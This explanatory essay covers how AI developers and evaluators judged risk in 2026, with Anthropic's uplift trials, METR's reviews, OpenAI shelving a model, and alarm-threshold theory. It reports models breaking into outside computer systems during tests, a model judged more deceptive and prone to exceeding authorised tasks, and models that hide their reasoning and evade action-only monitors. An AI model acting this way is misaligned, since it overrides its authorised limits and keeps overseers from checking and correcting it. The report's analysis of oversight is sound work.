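Anthropic had judged beforehand that an uplift of 5 would add significant risk and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. The model's score was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic still applied the safeguards it had promised for more dangerous models because, it said, it could not rule out that they were needed. These were mainly automatic filters that block hazardous answers and tighter security against theft of the model.

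That caution was reasonable, because each group had only about ten people. If the true averages lay at the ends of the margins of error, the uplift could have been as low as 1.3 (50 divided by 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 divided by 12). A trial of that size can't show whether a model is acceptable or dangerous, so the decision depended on how Anthropic weighed raising a false alarm against missing a real danger.

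A written plan is also a doubtful proxy, since a novice may be able to describe laboratory work without being able to do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with AI models or with only the internet, on tasks chosen to stand in for dangerous ones. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

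The result weakens the case that models of that period turned novices into capable laboratory workers, but it does not establish that the models were harmless. So few people finished that even a result of ten people with AI and five without would not have been statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers had released much stronger ones by the end of 2026.

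Anthropic still treats the danger as real. It treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached its lower biological threshold, which concerns known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. In a reply to a critic, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's filters by citing "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and possible attempts at misuse that the company had blocked. Mowshowitz reprinted the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Hong and colleagues' trial does not contradict Amodei if his results came from newer models or written tasks, but outsiders can't check that without the data.

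The promised response can also fail after a test has worked. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its filters for chemical and biological hazards had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known weapons upward, but still rated that risk no higher than "low".

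### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a risk report every few months, and METR reviewed parts of two of them in 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response, so the company appears to have listened in this case.

The October review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in which its models broke into outside computer systems during tests (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes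 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. They could therefore speak freely about what they had seen, though they had seen only a limited amount. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public report, and these made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied. They were also not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

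METR had far more access for its next study, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build better models might advance faster than anyone can test the results. In August, Anthropic defined its danger threshold as twice the pace of progress before AI began to help, and judged that it had not reached it.

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The team's main measure was an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before,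 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends heavily on the method used. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable methods gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear right answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. Whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of two could therefore depend on whether the threshold counts all the acceleration or only AI's share.

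METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since faster progress could worsen the danger under study, but it is also a convenient one for a company with competitors. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and it listed in general terms the evidence it could not discuss. Even so, readers must take much of the argument on trust. Compared with the October review, METR saw much more but could show the public a smaller share of it.

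Some of the withheld material concerned how sure Anthropic was of its position. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", without disclosing how close it was. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that it might plausibly have exceeded two, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

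In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a personal comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), saying that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to subpoena the full report, which METR has no power to do.

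### Anthropic's statement of 10 November

Five days after METR published, Anthropic amended its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, to say that it had met the threshold. In an earlier amendment, it had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic said it based the new statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

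A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stating that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A company that waits for proof from finished models will learn of a dangerous speed-up only after it has begun. Basing the decision on a forecast can give an earlier warning, but a forecast is harder for outsiders to check.

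The timing suggests that Anthropic may have heeded METR, but doesn't prove it. The company had its own data and had been close to the line since August. Securities law may also have played a part, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives executives a strong reason to disclose risks in it. No AI institute or evaluator in the United States could exert comparable pressure.

Meeting the threshold does not by itself stop work. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner on AI policy, has criticised the third version of Anthropic's policy for abandoning the company's commitments to slow or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are under control. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic had made sacrifices for safety elsewhere. A company that stops alone may let less careful competitors take the lead. But if the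 company can choose which steps to take after crossing a threshold, outsiders have little to hold it to.

The developer can also move the threshold. Anthropic brought three new versions of its policy into force between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates since the February report to the thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Revising a poor threshold is sensible when knowledge is changing fast, and Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its policy showing the changes. A company's own threshold is still a weaker constraint than a legal limit, which the company cannot rewrite.

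### OpenAI shelves a model

In September 2026, OpenAI's own tests led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters (2026) carried the news on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, which had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people authorised.

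OpenAI's testers found the problem before the model's public release, and managers who had the power to cancel the planned product did so because of the findings. Grünenthal, by contrast, withdrew thalidomide only after outsiders had raised the alarm. The decision delayed OpenAI, but the company could still compete and released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The case is weaker evidence about whether such systems work in general. Outsiders can't tell how bad GPT-6.1 Astra was, whether it would have caused harm (the usual difficulty with self-defeating warnings), or how OpenAI decided that its successor was good enough. The public is more likely to hear about a model that a company shelves than about a worrying result that managers accept, so one known success doesn't show how often companies fail to act on internal warnings.

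### Tests that lag behind the models

Once models score close to the maximum on a test, it can no longer distinguish a model that has barely reached a dangerous ability from one that is far beyond it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached that point by August 2026, and the company rated the risk "low" with less confidence than before.

Harder tasks take longer to design and run, and outside testers often have little time. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to check Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, and used five tasks. METR called the evaluation preliminary, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the text. METR did not try to judge whether the model was aligned or whether Anthropic was complying with its own policy. Readers who saw only that an independent group had tested the model might assume a much broader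 inspection.

Companies also use models they have not released. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic disclosed one in August called Model 2, which its staff were already using heavily and which it considered noticeably better than Mythos 5 for many internal tasks. A test just before public launch comes too late for a danger that arises while the company is using the model internally.

One remedy is to measure what is happening inside the developer, as METR did during its eleven weeks at Anthropic, instead of relying on tests of individual models. This captures the effects of unreleased models and has no maximum score. But it requires more access, takes months and produces evidence that experts can interpret in several ways. METR acknowledged that its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine the evidence they had seen.

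### Dependence on the developer

An evaluator that needs a company's permission has reason to avoid offending it. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not independent enough, had too few staff and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges compared this with financial auditing, where such ties would disqualify many people from the job.

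Gyges was responding to Amodei's promise to give embedded evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. The comparison leaves out the main source of a bank supervisor's power, which is that the bank cannot make the supervisor leave.

METR's conduct since then answers part of the criticism. In November it publicly questioned a judgement that Anthropic had made three months earlier, which a captured evaluator would have been less likely to do. Preparing for an outside review has also exposed errors. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In August, staff collecting material for METR found a fourth incident in a set of records that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about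 481 million records and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic chose to grant the access, decided which evidence the public could read, and could decline to renew the arrangement. Evaluators who criticise a company publicly also risk losing access to its next model. A law could settle this by guaranteeing evaluators access and letting them report confidential evidence to a government.

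### Models that are harder to oversee

Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of deception or forbidden plans. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that this evidence is getting weaker. The newest models can solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning reveals. In some simulated tests, they were also better at evading a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute judged that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

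When a test has become too easy, evaluators know that its results leave them uncertain. A model that conceals its reasoning could instead produce a reassuring result that is wrong. The concealment tests measured what models can do when researchers tell them to evade oversight, so they are not evidence that models in ordinary use routinely hide dangerous plans. But they do make it less reassuring when evaluators find no such plans.

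Developers have responded partly by using AI to watch AI. In Anthropic's search of 481 million records, an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million and Claude reviewed them. People could not have read that many, but the method relies on the reviewing model being competent and honest. Researchers can test this by planting examples of bad behaviour among the records, but only for kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of.

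### The International AI Safety Report and the IPCC

Like the IPCC's assessments, the International AI Safety Report is a review of research that a large group of scientists prepares for governments. It is produced much faster than the IPCC's assessments, which each take years. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. Even a yearly report on AI can be out of date, however. The second full report appeared before METR's reviews, Anthropic's announcement and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

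The reports come out quickly partly because governments do not have to approve the text, whereas delegates to the IPCC can hold up a sentence. More than 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development nominated advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what to publish. However, governments find it easier to ignore a text they have never approved. Bengio also campaigns under his own name for stronger controls on AI, which gives sceptics a reason to question his neutrality, though about a hundred experts contributed to each full report.

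The UN panel has a stronger political mandate because the General Assembly created it and appoints its members. The members write their own reports, as Bengio's team does, and cover only civilian uses of AI. Neither body can require a company to hand over a model, or require Anthropic to hand over the evidence it removed from METR's assessment.

The two fields differ most in their evidence. The IPCC can draw on more than a century of temperature records and on projections old enough to check. Bengio's team relies on a few years of research, much of it about models that companies have since replaced, and on documents from developers with a commercial interest in the conclusions. More government approval or a longer review would not supply the missing evidence. The first full report described the resulting "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may impose measures that prove unnecessary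 if they act early, but may leave themselves too little time to prevent harm if they wait for stronger evidence.

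## How strong the evidence must be before sounding the alarm

In Sydney, John Newlinds took thalidomide out of the hospital pharmacy on evidence that William McBride still wanted to check with animal tests. If Newlinds was wrong, his patients would only have to take a different sedative, but if he was right and waited, more children would be born with malformations. When one error is so much worse than the other, it makes sense to act on weak evidence. Signal detection theory, a statistical method for making decisions from unclear evidence, can be used to calculate how weak that evidence can be.

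### Deriving the threshold

Suppose investigators can give each technology a single score for the evidence that it is harmful. Harmful technologies score higher on average than harmless ones, but chance and measurement error make the two groups' scores overlap. Several people taking a safe drug may happen to fall ill, and a small study of a dangerous drug may find no sign of harm.

In the simplest version, the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. Statisticians call the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, d′ ("d-prime"). If d′ is 0, the evidence cannot distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. A randomly chosen harmful case will outscore a randomly chosen harmless one 76 per cent of the time if d′ is 1, and 92 per cent of the time if it is 2.

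Lowering the alarm threshold catches more real dangers but also sets off more false alarms. It is worth lowering as long as the extra misses prevented matter more than the extra false alarms. At the best threshold the two balance:

likelihood ratio = [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [extra cost of a false alarm / extra cost of a miss]

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a score is to come from a harmful case than from a harmless one. The first bracket is the odds that a suspected danger is harmless before anyone weighs the evidence, which follow from the base rate. The second bracket compares the extra costs of the two errors. They are called "extra" because correct decisions also have costs. The extra cost of a false alarm is what people lose by acting against something harmless instead of leaving it alone. The extra cost of a miss is the harm done minus what people would have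 lost even if they had acted in time, since precautions cost money and may not prevent all the harm.

The right-hand side gives a critical ratio, and the alarm should sound whenever the likelihood ratio is above it. With bell curves, the threshold can also be written as a score, in standard deviations above the harmless average:

threshold = d′/2 + ln(critical ratio) / d′

### A worked example

Suppose 5 per cent of suspected dangers are real and missing one does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. The odds that a suspected danger is harmless are 19 to 1, so the critical ratio is 19 × 0.01 = 0.19. The alarm should therefore sound even when the evidence is five times as likely to come from a harmless case as from a real danger. Equivalently, it should sound whenever the chance of a real danger, given the evidence, is above about 1 per cent.

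| | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2 | d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dangers caught | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Harmless cases that set off the alarm | 88% | 43% | 17% |
| Alarms that are false | 94% | 89% | 77% |
| Cost of errors per 1,000 suspected dangers (one false alarm = 1) | 910 | 579 | 263 |

The best available policy can produce far more false alarms than true warnings. At d′ = 1, a thousand suspected dangers produce about 49 true warnings, 833 false alarms and one miss, or 17 false alarms for every true one. Someone who judged the warners by that ratio might conclude that they were incompetent, but never warning would lead to a loss of 5,000, more than five times the loss under this policy.

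Warning about everything would produce a loss of 950, however, so evidence this weak reduces the loss by only 40. Better evidence reduces it much more. At d′ = 2 the alarm sounds for half as many harmless cases, although 89 per cent of alarms are still false because real dangers are rare. Larger studies are one way to raise d′. Quadrupling the number of people in a trial halves the random error in its averages and so doubles d′. Anthropic's test of whether its model helped novices plan a biological weapon had only about ten people in each group, so a larger trial could have raised d′ a lot.

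Many sciences instead fix the false-positive rate at 5 per cent, whatever the stakes. At d′ = 1, that rule would catch only 26 per cent of real dangers, and about 79 per cent of its alarms would still be false. The total loss would be about 3,750, roughly four times that of the best policy. The convention makes sense in a journal, where a false finding can mislead later researchers for years, but it was never meant for deciding whether to keep selling a drug.

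### Red, amber and green lights for AI

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) applies this model to AI regulation. If the critical ratio is tiny, the threshold is so low that almost any result would set off the alarm, so the regulator should show a red light and intervene without waiting for the next experiment. If the ratio is huge, no plausible result would justify intervening, so the regulator should give the product a green light. If the ratio falls in the amber zone between these extremes, the evidence could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

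A red light requires a miss to be far more harmful than a false alarm. In one illustration, Kaivanto sets the threshold for red roughly where only four harmless cases in a thousand would escape the alarm. By that standard the worked example is amber, because 12 per cent of harmless cases would still escape at d′ = 1. To turn it red, a miss would have to be about 440 times as harmful as a false alarm, or about 28,000 times at d′ = 2. Better science therefore widens the amber zone, because it makes waiting for the next result more worthwhile.

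Distrust of science narrows the amber zone. People who think the research is worthless or politically biased in effect set d′ to 0, and the zone disappears. Each group then follows its own view of the harms, so one demands an end to all restrictions on AI and another demands that development stop. Kaivanto suggests that this could polarise a society even if everyone were willing to make trade-offs.

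The model also helps justify regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm tests a new product under supervision, on a small scale and for a limited time, usually about six months. These limits cap the harm a mistake can do, which keeps the product in the amber zone while the regulator and the firm learn about its risks. Britain's financial regulator popularised the idea in 2016, and the country's medicines regulator opened a sandbox for AI medical devices in 2024. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one AI sandbox.

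Kaivanto thinks general-purpose models fit badly in sandboxes because nobody can list everything people will do with them. A medical device has a known use, so a regulator can estimate the costs of approving a bad one and of blocking a good one. A general-purpose model may write letters, operate other software or help a criminal, and a copy that runs on a private computer can easily cross borders. Without a list of uses, the regulator has no cost ratio to put into the formula. He concludes that any case for testing such models in sandboxes needs a different theoretical basis.

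This problem extends beyond sandboxes, because nobody can calculate an alarm threshold for a general-purpose model as a whole without being able to estimate the costs. A regulator can still ask a narrower question, such as whether to require filters that stop the model from helping with biological weapons, where both the hazard and the precaution are specific. Kaivanto insists on specifying both whenever a threshold is calculated, since an unnecessary filter and an unnecessary ban have different costs. But narrow questions will miss any danger that nobody has thought to ask about.

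### The weak and strong precautionary principle

Governments were acting on incomplete evidence long before anyone built such a model. The precautionary principle grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s. Its best-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not delay "cost-effective measures" just because the science is still uncertain. Kaivanto calls the weak principle a patch for the mismatch between the fixed 5 per cent convention in science and the needs of governments, which must weigh the harm from both kinds of error.

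Strong versions go further, such as the Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in Wisconsin in 1998. It covers any threat to health or the environment, does not mention costs, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. Widukind Lenz's demand of Grünenthal was close to this. In 2002 the president of Friends of the Earth, Brent Blackwelder, told a US Senate committee that the principle forbids a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Taken literally, that requires a certainty no study can provide.

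The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), objected that the strong form of the principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option, including doing nothing. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from another thalidomide, but some people die waiting for drugs that work. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Blocking genetically modified crops avoids an ecological risk but may also deprive poor countries of cheaper, healthier food.

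Sunstein attributed the precautionary principle's appeal to habits of thought that lead people to consider only one side of a choice. People feel losses more keenly than missed gains, worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to assume that nature is safe and new technology is not. They also overlook the side effects of regulation. For example, a strict limit on arsenic in tap water might raise costs so much that small water companies close and their customers dig wells whose water contains even more arsenic.

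Defenders of the principle reply that he attacked a version few people hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the paralysis argument works only if any risk can trigger the principle and if acting and not acting are about equally dangerous. Most versions apply only to severe harms, and the two dangers are often far from equal. The risk that his patients might sleep worse did not stop Newlinds from acting against thalidomide. The reply is convincing in that case, but less so for a technology that might cause a catastrophe and might also cure diseases.

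The weak form avoids paralysis because it lets governments weigh costs on both sides. Sunstein accepted it as sensible but called it a truism. The philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees that it is a truism, and treats it as a rule about which arguments and methods are admissible when a threat is serious. It rules out "we are not yet certain" as a sufficient reason for inaction, along with methods that need precise probabilities to give an answer. The weak form was evidently not obvious to everyone, since in a poll Sunstein himself cited, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming until its danger was certain.

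Still, the weak principle does not say how much evidence is enough. Sunstein proposed matching the response to the evidence, with weak evidence justifying more research, stronger evidence a public disclosure, and stronger evidence still a regulation. The formula supports this, because a cheap response does little damage when it turns out to be unnecessary. If a needless disclosure costs a thousandth as much as a miss, it is worth making at a probability of about 0.1 per cent. A ban that costs a tenth as much as a miss needs about 9 per cent. (These figures assume that both measures would work. A disclosure that people ignore prevents nothing, however little it costs.)

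Industry groups have responded with an "innovation principle". In its mild form, the principle is that governments should count the benefits lost by blocking a new product. The formula already includes these in the harm from a false alarm. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, went further in 2019 and argued that speculative concerns about AI should not hold back concrete benefits. Kaivanto considers this the reverse of the strongest precautionary principle, because it gives almost no weight to missed dangers rather than to false alarms.

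The same argument is now taking place in AI law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper that applies the precautionary principle to AI, notes that the principle has spread from environmental protection to public health and dangerous technologies. It also quotes the complaint that SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, would make "AI business too risky in California". Both the possible harm from AI and the burden on business belong in the formula, and the dispute is about how large each one is.

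### When nobody knows the odds or the costs

If a hazard has never occurred, there are no records to take the 5 per cent or the factor of 100 from. *When should the fire alarm go off*, a forum post that uses the same kind of model, examined what happens when people misjudge the odds of a disaster by a factor of 20. Underestimating the odds could do far more damage than overestimating them, especially when the disaster was very unlikely and very severe.

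In the worked example, at d′ = 1, someone who overestimates the odds of danger tenfold will sound the alarm almost every time, and the expected loss rises only from 910 to 950. Someone who underestimates the odds tenfold will miss more than half of the real dangers, and the expected loss rises to about 2,900.

That apparent support for the alarm-raisers depends on a miss being 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is only ten times as bad and the authorities keep the old threshold, their policy leads to losses of about 840, compared with 500 if they ignored every suspected danger. A warner who exaggerates the harm can therefore leave a society worse off than if it had no warning system. The two sides in a dispute about AI may agree on every experimental result and still set very different thresholds, because one expects a false alarm to cause a few months' delay and the other expects it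 to set medical progress back a decade.

Human extinction makes the formula even harder to apply. If someone treats extinction as an infinite loss, the critical ratio falls to zero and the formula requires an alarm whatever the evidence. If an opponent also treats the freedom to innovate as infinitely valuable, the formula gives no answer. Kaivanto excludes infinite losses because they make trade-offs impossible. An enormous but finite loss is legitimate, but it makes the decision depend on tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well.

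Some philosophers favor decision rules that don't use probabilities. The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, while the minimax regret rule picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates both with a case by Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and an iron compound might save it. Losing the lake is scored at −12, and adding the compound, which harms animals that drink the water, is scored at −5.

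| | The compound saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the compound | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, doing nothing is the better choice, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding the compound. Under minimax regret, adding the compound is better, because its largest possible regret is 5 points, compared with 7 for doing nothing. Both rules have defenders who call them precautionary, so people who set probabilities aside can still disagree about what caution requires.

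Maximin can also require absurd caution, since following it means giving up a large gain to avoid a slightly worse loss. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would therefore use it only when the odds are unknown, the rejected options could end in an unacceptable outcome, the threat is realistic, and people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. Climate change arguably meets these conditions. The last condition is hard to meet for AI, because many people care a great deal about the gains they hope it will bring.

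### Losses that nobody can undo

The simple model treats each decision as final, but a government that delays a product can usually allow it later. If it allows a product that does irreversible damage, a later ban won't undo that damage. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the reversible option therefore has additional value if people expect to learn more. Leaving a forest standing, for example, lets people decide next year whether to fell it, using what they have learned by then.

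Kaivanto adds this value to the cost of a miss, which lowers the threshold for precaution. In the worked example, raising d′ from 1 to 2 cuts the cost per thousand suspected dangers from 910 to 579, which gives an idea of the value's size. Waiting for the better evidence is therefore worthwhile if the delay costs less than about a third of a false alarm per case and nothing goes wrong in the meantime.

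A pause in which nobody learns anything has no such value, which is one reason to prefer rules that produce evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the main task for AI governance now is to help people identify, study and debate risks, not necessarily to settle all the substantive rules. It also points out that early research on global warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it. A government that waited for proof of harm would have ignored that research.

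The risk of irreversible harm is not always a reason to block an activity or to wait. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so each year spent studying the climate before cutting emissions commits the world to changes it cannot easily reverse. If an unreleased AI model is already speeding up a company's research, postponing a decision lets the suspected hazard continue.

### Alarms that cost future trust

People remember false alarms and may stop listening to later warnings. The AI researcher Katja Grace thinks that warners worry about this too much. Using the fable of the boy who cried wolf, she argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than running up the hill for nothing, it is worth putting up with as many as 99 false alarms for each wolf driven off. The boy was lying, but people now also accuse honest warners of crying wolf when what they warned of does not happen. Grace fears that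 this keeps people who see real risks from AI from speaking up, because they believe they will get only one chance to raise the alarm.

Her figure is the break-even point, at which an alarm is expected to do as much harm as good. It also assumes that people keep responding to alarms. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) examined what a forecaster should do if people stop responding. They put the cost of responding at $60, for six villagers each losing an hour's work at $10, and the loss from a wolf at $600, for three sheep. On these figures, the boy should call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent, which could make up to 90 per cent of his alarms false. The villagers in the story stopped responding at a false-alarm rate of about 67 per cent.

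To model this, Roulston and Smith let only a fraction q of people act on a warning. If a danger has probability p, the cost of acting is C and the loss from an unprotected disaster is L, then:

expected cost after a warning = qC + (1 − q)pL

They assumed that q rises with the threshold t, the lowest probability at which the forecaster issues a warning:

q = t^λ

The exponent λ measures how intolerant the audience is of false alarms. When λ is 0, everyone always responds, as in Grace's calculation. The larger λ is, the more of the audience a forecaster loses by warning at low probabilities.

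In one case, taking precautions cost a hundredth of the potential loss and people were mildly intolerant of false alarms (λ of about 0.2). A forecaster who ignored this intolerance would warn at a probability of 1 per cent, and only 40 per cent of people would respond. The best threshold was about 30 per cent, which raised the response to 79 per cent and cut the average cost by more than half. When people were less tolerant (λ = 1) and precautions were very cheap, the best threshold was about 58 per cent. The British weather service was using 60 per cent for its early warnings of severe weather at the time.

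This is a serious objection to Grace's arithmetic, but it is weaker for the dangers she has in mind. The large savings came when high-probability forecasts were common. When they were rare and users were very intolerant, raising the threshold saved less than 5 per cent, because those users acted only on near-certain warnings and the forecaster could seldom give one. Silence also does more harm when the danger is a catastrophe. If a scientist sees a 20 per cent chance of a disaster and keeps quiet to protect her credibility, the disaster may happen before she can use that credibility.

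Roulston and Smith recommended that forecasters publish the probability unadjusted and leave each user to decide whether to act, since a plain "warning" or "no warning" depends on an unstated guess about users' costs and their tolerance for false alarms. Grace wants people to keep detailed records of predictions and score them, so that someone who warned of a 5 per cent chance does not lose all credibility when nothing happens. She concedes that low probabilities can also give an alarmist an excuse for any number of failed warnings.

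Scoring forecasters on their results works well for a weather service, which makes thousands of forecasts, but someone who gives a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe has made only one. If no catastrophe happens, people learn little about whether the estimate was sound, because a catastrophe with a true chance of 5 per cent would not happen 95 per cent of the time. The forecaster can build a record on smaller predictions, such as when models will reach a given ability, but skill at those may not carry over to judging catastrophes.

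Unlike Grace, who describes how people ought to treat false alarms, Roulston and Smith described how people might actually behave. However, they assumed the curve linking compliance to the threshold, and acknowledged that the real relationship was poorly understood. They also noted that people copy their neighbours and may react mainly to recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold would change over time.

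## How often warnings about technology have been wrong

Someone who gives a single warning of catastrophe has no track record, but researchers can pool warnings from many people and count how many came true. In one such count, 13 of 31 health warnings were false alarms. In another, researchers examined 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted on a false alarm, and agreed with the critics in only four.

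### Mazur's 31 health warnings

In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Allan Mazur (2004) asked whether people could tell true warnings from false ones at the start. He took his cases from an earlier list by Edward Lawless of public controversies over technology in the United States between 1948 and 1971, which included fluoridated water, the pesticide DDT, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. With 30 to 50 years of hindsight, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings true and 13 false, a false alarm ratio of 42 per cent.

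The source of a warning was the best indicator of whether it was true. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own rather than among other health scares. The amount of news coverage made no difference, and neither did unusual efforts by journalists or their sources to increase it. Heavy publicity is therefore no reason to believe or dismiss a warning.

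These clues can mislead in individual cases. Rachel Carson warned in *Silent Spring* (1962) that DDT was harming wildlife, and she was right about the birds. But she did not work at a research institution, as J. W. Anderson points out in *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a *Resources* review of Mazur's book. Her readers also remembered two recent scares, over thalidomide and weedkiller on cranberries.

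Lawless had chosen controversies, so Mazur's list leaves out warnings that attracted little attention. A reviewer in the journal *Choice* noted that nobody had made a comparable study of ignored warnings that later proved true. The list also has only 31 cases. Even if they were a random selection, the true share of valid warnings could plausibly lie between about 41 and 74 per cent.

### The 88 alleged false positives

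Critics of the precautionary principle say it leads governments to regulate imaginary dangers. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tested this claim on the critics' own examples in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 alleged cases of overreaction. Most came from four books, one of them Mazur's.

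Hansen and Tickner returned to the cases in the European Environment Agency's 2013 collection on early warnings. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* sets two conditions for a regulatory false positive. A regulator must have acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and scientists must later have concluded with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. Hansen and Tickner set the threshold for high confidence at 67 per cent.

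| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| No regulator acted | 11 | Measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
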